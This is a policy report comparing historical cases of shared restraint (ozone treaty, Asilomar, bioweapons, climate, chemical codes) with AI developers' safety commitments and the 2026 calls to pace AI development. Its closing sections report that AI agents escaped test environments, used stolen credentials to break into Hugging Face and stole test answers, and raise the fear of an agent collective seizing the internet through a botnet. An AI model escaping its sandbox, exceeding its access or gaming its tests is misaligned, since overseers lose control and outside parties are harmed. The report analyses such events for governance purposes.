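In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet established that CFCs caused it. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) points out that nobody had seen environmental damage from ozone loss either. *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* (Pielke) rejects the familiar story that scientific consensus drove the policy. The order of events partly supports this view, because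 governments began negotiating before the main scientific questions were settled.

Industry didn't have good substitutes for CFCs ready. DuPont, a major producer, had stopped looking for them at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Companies developed them anyway because the treaty meant customers would have to buy them, and an American tax on CFCs soon narrowed the price gap.

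DuPont and the main US industry group endorsed international limits during the negotiations. They expected strict American rules anyway and did not want foreign competitors to avoid the cost. AI companies now similarly say they want to move together with their competitors, but the chemical companies took that position when the US government looked ready to act alone.

The Protocol also barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. As a simplified example of how such a rule can work, suppose each of ten countries gains half a point from trade with each partner and loses 3 points by keeping the treaty. If members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders, a country gains by joining only once at least eight of the other nine have joined. With seven in, it would get 0.5 points by joining and 1 by staying out. If a fund covered 2 of the 3 points,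 a country would gain by joining once six others had.

The trade rule alone didn't bring in China and India, which could make CFCs themselves and might have supplied a separate bloc. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay for poorer countries to switch from CFCs. China joined soon afterward and India in 1992. Richer countries had contributed more than $847 million to the fund by early 1999.

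The treaty's members could also tighten limits on chemicals it already covered by a two-thirds majority vote. The new limits bound every member, so the treaty could keep up with the science. The target for developed countries went from a 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1999 to a complete phaseout by 1996. Countries have now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

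Some people cheated, and industry estimates in the 1990s suggested that smugglers had supplied up to 20% of the CFCs in use. DeSombre expected this trade to fade as old car air conditioners wore out. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note that in 2019 researchers traced a rise in emissions of one CFC to China. Monitoring stations had detected the gas in the air, so nobody had to enter a factory to discover the problem, and emissions soon fell again.

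### Recombinant DNA: a short pause in a small field

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors. They had no evidence that such work had hurt anyone, but scientists seem to have kept to the pause until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into conditions for its grants in 1976.

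The pause was easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months, few laboratories had the necessary skills, and no company yet had a product to lose. Scientists also build their reputations by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the result or admit the breach. Restraint became harder once researchers had more to gain. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a loop of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe. They destroyed the resulting material, and the breach became public within months.

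### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

The organizers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. Governments had already agreed to ban them in a convention that opened for signature in 1972 and took effect a month after the conference. The United States had given up its own program in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

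Soviet leaders joined the convention and then expanded a secret program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Prominent Soviet biologists had encouraged them by arguing that the new genetic techniques could produce better weapons. Much as Haas's theory would predict, expert advice changed what the state wanted, but in this case it increased the state's interest in weapons.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

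Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders thought the same, inspections might have helped by reassuring them about American compliance. If they wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, inspections would have helped mainly by exposing them to a penalty.

### Genome editing: one scientist was enough

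Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes in ways that later generations can inherit. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit, hosted by the American, British and Chinese science academies and others, said it would be "irresponsible" to use it to create children until it was safe enough and had broad support in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

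Several American scientists had known something of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies, and some had advised him against them, but none made them public. The summit had not made anyone responsible for receiving or acting on such a warning. Chinese guidelines already forbade the work but carried no clear criminal penalty. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

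In 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a temporary global moratorium on editing human sperm, eggs or embryos to create genetically modified children. Other leading scientists thought a formal moratorium went too far, and governments did not negotiate a treaty. More than 70 countries had prohibited the practice by 2020, but by 2025 start-ups were raising money to develop it.

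Other clinics did not rush to follow the breach. A clinic gains little from being second to edit an embryo and loses little by waiting. A developer that broke an AI pause might gain a lasting lead, so its rivals would have much more reason to break it too.

### Climate: firm science, weak joint action

The evidence that people are warming the planet has become much stronger than the evidence against CFCs was in 1987. A 1988 conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from that year's level by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen 32%, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg promised to meet the target, but none did.

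Governments also tried making their promises conditional on one another's, as some people now propose for AI. Before the Kyoto conference in 1997, European governments offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same. The others refused, and the Europeans settled for 8%.

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract broad participation, make its members comply and require large cuts, all at once. The Kyoto Protocol did none of these. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was emitting 30% more than its target in 2005. Nearly every country joined an earlier climate convention and every member complied, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett says the 2015 Paris agreement has not given countries the assurance they need about one another either.

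When some countries limit emissions, heavy industry can move to those that don't. A country can therefore benefit from staying out of a climate treaty, whereas countries outside the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, lost access to the chemicals it controlled. Almost all economic activity also involves fossil fuels, while CFCs had a limited set of uses. Barrett recommends separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. Governments did this for one group of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons, by adding them to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. For AI, the equivalent would be to start with the practice that is easiest to check and punish, even if it isn't the most dangerous.

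### What studies of many treaties found

Case studies can't show how often treaties succeed. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues therefore collected the quantitative research on whether treaties among more than two countries achieved their aims, and published their results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They found 224 studies. Hoffman told Nautilus that about 82 reported enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

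Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature of these treaties that looked promising. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries seemed to do better, which gives some support to starting an AI agreement with the United States and China.

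Barrett uses a steel dispute to show how trade rules are enforced. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The ruling entitled the European Union to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The breach had hurt the Europeans, and they could easily retaliate. A government that abuses its own citizens usually does no such harm to other governments, so they have less reason to punish it, which may be why transparency achieved so little in the treaties studied. In an AI race, a rival that learned of cheating would have a strong reason to respond.

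The comparisons could mislead in either direction, because governments choose which treaties to join. Governments that already intend to comply may sign first, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Governments also write treaties about problems that are getting worse, which makes the treaties look less effective than they are. Enforcement clauses may work, or they may be more common in treaties whose members were already determined to succeed. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* argues that experiments could supplement observational studies for this reason. The average for environmental treaties is also a poor guide to a treaty as unusual as the Montreal Protocol.

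### A code of conduct without penalties

Voluntary codes among companies face similar problems. American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Their trade association required all members to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets and assess its own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

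In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. About 130 of the firms belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

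Members started out polluting more than comparable firms, and they did not cut pollution faster afterward. In some analyses, they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' progress could have credited the code with an improvement that was happening anyway.

Selection may also affect this result, because members might have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox therefore compared firms with their own earlier records. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no sign of a benefit. This check is weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. The study measured only emissions, so the code may have improved other things, such as preparation for accidents.

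Dirtier firms joined, a problem that Lenox (2004) discusses as adverse selection in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. A code that can't exclude bad performers may attract them, because membership makes them look like everyone else. An AI safety pledge that nobody checks could appeal to careless developers for the same reason.

King and Lenox contrast the code with the US nuclear industry's safety body, which had a regulator behind it. The body twice gave the regulator its findings about a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Effective industry programs tend to combine outside pressure with impartial checks, King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business). The chemical industry later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program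 with outside verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002).

Governments' voluntary codes can fail in a similar way. Four years after countries adopted a World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad, most informants interviewed about four high-income countries knew of no significant policy change the code had caused, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*.

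### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

The ozone treaty and the pause on recombinant DNA are the clearest successes among the five cases. In both, a small group could provide most of the restraint needed at the start, the request was specific, others had a fair chance of noticing a breach, and someone could eventually withhold trade or money from those who refused. Restraint also demanded little, or came to demand less. Both agreements began amid serious doubts about the danger, so firm science was not one of the shared conditions. With so few cases, nobody can tell which of the shared conditions was essential.

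AI most resembles earlier cases of shared restraint in the number of parties. Only a few companies train the most capable models, although open-weight models later spread similar capabilities more widely.

Companies and governments would have much to lose from restraint on AI. A pause would delay the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, and governments see military uses in AI, as Soviet leaders did in biology. DuPont could sell the replacement for the CFCs it gave up. A developer with a safer kind of AI might likewise profit from a rule requiring it, but no such substitute for frontier models is available.

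The red lines proposed for AI are also vague, which leaves the kind of uncertainty that ended cooperation in the threshold experiments. By contrast, governments could list the chemicals to phase out, and Berg's group could name the experiments to postpone.

Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than it was with CFCs, because a model running in a private data center leaves no trace in the air. Large data centers are hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside what their computers are doing.

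The United States and its allies control the most advanced chips, which gives them some power over countries that stay out of an agreement. The ozone treaty's trade rule gave its members similar power, but this kind of power is weaker against a country that can supply itself. China makes its own AI chips, just as it made its own CFCs, so it would probably need something in return for joining.

Governments could change some of these conditions. The ozone negotiators didn't wait for a disaster, which suggests that states could act on AI without a crisis, though the discovery of the ozone hole added urgency. They also didn't wait for industry to volunteer. DuPont wanted the same limits for everyone once it expected strict limits at home, and AI companies might push harder for a common rule if they expected the US government to restrict them anyway.

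## Do AI developers keep the commitments they share?

AI companies have made two main rounds of joint safety promises since 2023. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, they mostly decide for themselves what the promises mean and whether they have kept them.

### The White House and Seoul promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

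1. have testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of their models, inside and outside the company;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find security flaws;
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and can't do, and the results of safety tests;
7. support research on AI's risks to society;
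8. use AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these promises limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the text, each framework had to say when a risk would become "intolerable", and the companies promised not to develop or deploy models beyond that point. Each company could choose its own threshold.

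Four more companies joined later, making 20. Three of the 20 are Chinese. Zhipu AI signed at Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined afterward. By December 2025, ten months after the summit in France, 12 companies had published frameworks. Six, including the three Chinese companies, had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and IBM and Samsung had published only narrower documents. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026.

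### From a test to a safeguard

A safety framework links a dangerous capability to the protection it calls for. Anthropic's policy on chemical and biological weapons shows how this worked in 2025:

1. **The threshold.** The policy required stronger protection for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons.
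2. **The test.** Anthropic measured how much its models helped novices and how well they could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.
3. **The decision.** In May 2025 the company concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.
4. **The safeguards.** It activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal a model.
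5. **The backstop.** If the required safeguards had not been ready, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy the model.

The third step is not always clear-cut. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, reports that after nine months and a randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. A framework can require safeguards in that zone, but the evidence may not persuade a rival or a government to do the same.

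Other companies use similar thresholds but have no common test for them. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach different conclusions without either breaking its own rules.

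### What the companies have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks, up from three in the 2024 edition. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to tests that draw out a model's full abilities, since weaker tests could pass a dangerous model. The comparison covers only the written policies, so it doesn't show whether the companies follow them.

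In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that the documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83%, Anthropic at 80% and Apple lowest at 13%.

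| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share risk information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores reported there.) These scores are hard to interpret because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it, and only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish evidence. The 92% average on identifying AI-generated sound and images can also mislead, because half the companies made no models that produce either. Among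 those that did, the average was still 84%.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on only 76% of the results before discussing them. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. Rivals reading the same documents will also struggle to tell whether a company kept its promise.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical guidance on safety. But it was founded by companies that were already active in this area, and many of the other ten don't build frontier models. The Forum seems to have attracted more careful companies, whereas Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more, so comparing members with outsiders doesn't show what membership changed in either case.

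### How the scores have moved

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is newer and relies on more than published promises. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to June 3 and the companies' answers to a survey. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 2 is a C. The table also gives the scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

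| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Safety framework, summer | Existential safety, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
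| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Among the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's score rose. The gap between first and last grew from 1.69 to 2.19 points, so the companies did not converge. The institute added indicators between the editions, and changes of a few hundredths of a point mean little, but the drops at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously.

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades are judgments rather than measurements. But readers can check its most important finding in the companies' own documents. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, and that some cited their competitors' behavior.

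### Following a policy, and being safer because of it

A company can publish a safety framework and not follow it, or follow it without becoming much safer. Outsiders know most about whether companies have published frameworks, because that is the easiest to check.

Promises of access have been easier to check than promises about companies' internal practices. Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

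The main source of evidence about conduct inside a company is usually the company itself. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the August 2026 report disclosed that AI agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic therefore kept its promise to report, and in doing so revealed a serious lapse. A company that behaved worse might look better than Anthropic if it disclosed nothing.

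Karnofsky gives the best evidence that a framework has changed what a developer does. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around their safeguards) without a policy much like the one it had. The work required help from many departments with other priorities, and some customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Because leadership had publicly set the goal, employees could insist on it. Karnofsky helped run the policy, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also reports less flattering results. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and worries that the focus on stolen model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security. If he is right about security, following a policy closely can sometimes make a company less safe than it could have been.

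### Promises that depend on rivals

When METR proposed these frameworks in 2023, it already suggested letting a developer relax its rules because of its rivals. The developer could continue its work despite the danger if others were taking unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

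OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's clauses work the other way around, by listing when rivals' behavior obliges it to show restraint. They appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July:

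- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety, it will "meet or exceed" their level of protection, and delay if necessary.
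- If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but "will not necessarily delay".

The second clause resembles a strategy for the stag hunt. If two developers adopt it and nobody else is close, each must keep strong safeguards when both already have them, but neither breaks its promise when both lack them. The clause could therefore sustain joint restraint once it exists, but it gives neither developer a reason to go first.

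The first clause requires a leader to delay first, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but this duty ends when the follower catches up, unless the follower is also careful. Neither clause requires a delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

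Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. It now says that the second test would not be met if AI were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing progress by as much. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rival could not tell from the text alone when Anthropic's promises would take effect.

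### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment on February 24. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

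Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Gan's model of competing labs only partly supports the argument, because restraint by one lab still lowers the risk in the model, though far less than a common rule would. Pausing alone would make the world less safe only if the careful lab's presence at the frontier also reduced risk substantially.

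Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. Its next level of safeguards would probably have required protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need it within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that without a pause, possibly one lasting years. Judging that a model had reached the threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, so employees felt enormous pressure to judge that it hadn't. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, any promise to stop has this weakness if it relies on the promiser's own tests.

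He also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies near the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity. But that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by racing while the other holds back. To rule out a joint pause, he would have to show that these companies would also prefer everyone racing to everyone pausing. He declines to name the companies, so readers can't check whether they would.

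Anthropic replaced the old commitment with published Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks that other developers already create, its board and an internal oversight trust must approve. Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the new policy has to happen before a release (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change.

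The dispute became more public on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the center also cites the February change and accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

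The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its pledge. Their claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company announced the new policy and Karnofsky published a long defense of it the same day. The signatures also don't show agreement on a remedy. They include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. David Krueger, who also signed, sat on the panel that gave Anthropic the highest grade in the industry, but that grade was a C+, so the two judgments are compatible.

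In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson answers that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The third of Anthropic's clauses about rivals fits that aim because it commits the company to copy better safeguards when they cost about the same, but a race to the top on those terms can't produce a pause.

### Shared norms or cheap promises?

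The companies appear to be behaving more alike, and shared norms may be the reason. The number of frameworks rose from three to 12 in 16 months, most of them cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and even Meta, long a low scorer, has published more about how it identifies risks. But Californian and European rules were by then pushing companies in the same direction, which weakens the growth in frameworks as evidence of a voluntary norm.

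Alternatively, companies may adopt commitments that are easy to meet and drop those that would put them behind competitors. This explanation fits the broad pattern better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, while few showed that they shared information with governments. All 12 frameworks include safeguards for released models, but four of the leading developers have retreated from promises to pause.

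Anthropic spent money and staff time on preventing jailbreaks, and the work frustrated some customers. It went ahead without waiting for every rival to do the same, but it did not have to give up its competitive position. Companies seem willing to accept such burdens for safety as long as they can keep pace with their competitors. A pause is the one measure that makes keeping pace impossible unless the others pause too.

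The retreat from unilateral pledges therefore doesn't show that developers would break a joint one. Anthropic still promises to match its rivals' safeguards, but that promise hasn't been tested, and it applies only if the company has strong evidence about every rival. Anthropic recommends that third parties, probably with government backing, judge every frontier developer's case for safety. Without such judges, each company has to assess its rivals largely from what those rivals choose to publish.

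## Why did the calls of 2026 to slow down together not produce a joint slowdown?

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four of the biggest AI developers said within hours of one another that AI development should slow down. They helped decide what gets built, and each could see that the others had said the same. By early December, the developers had no binding agreement, and none was known to be holding back because the others were.

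### From Davos to the staff letter

The idea had come up in January at a World Economic Forum panel in Davos. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the obstacle was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. He argued that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the pace would be up to him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could agree on it.

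On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. At the same time, it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic asked for the option to pause but did not propose using it yet.

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They had used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

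A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The employees asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...", but they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which did not require them to give anything up, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

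### Nine hours in September

Amodei made his own proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

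He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

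Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Only the second and third steps would be a joint slowdown, and Anthropic could not take them alone. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. With current models, he wrote, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

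Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours from start to finish. They agreed on a direction but differed on how to begin. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start work.

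A week later an OpenAI agent escaped from a training environment, and the company paused training for the second time since July. It later said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's claim about the cost is self-reported but plausible, because its rivals had not promised to stop too. OpenAI acted alone after its own failure, so this was not coordination in the sense used here.

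### An accord that left out the slowdown

President Trump rejected the September calls and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On September 29 he brought the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) summarizes its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

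The accord set no limit on how fast anyone could develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord did bring in Meta and Nvidia, which had not been among the four companies on September 12.

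### Two proposals in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under this law, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. He reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps toward the framework. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

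On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested that all developers measure capability by how well a model predicts text. They also wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to say it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that passed it.

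Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but doubted that the measure was a good one. In the three months after September 12, the two companies had moved from agreeing that AI should slow down to discussing how to measure it, but they had not agreed on how much to slow down.

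### What held the companies back

The calls to slow down stated no limit, so a developer could say it had slowed down whether it delayed one model by a week or stopped training for a year. No company could tell whether a rival was doing its part, or show that it was doing its own. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were in a similar position when they didn't know the threshold.

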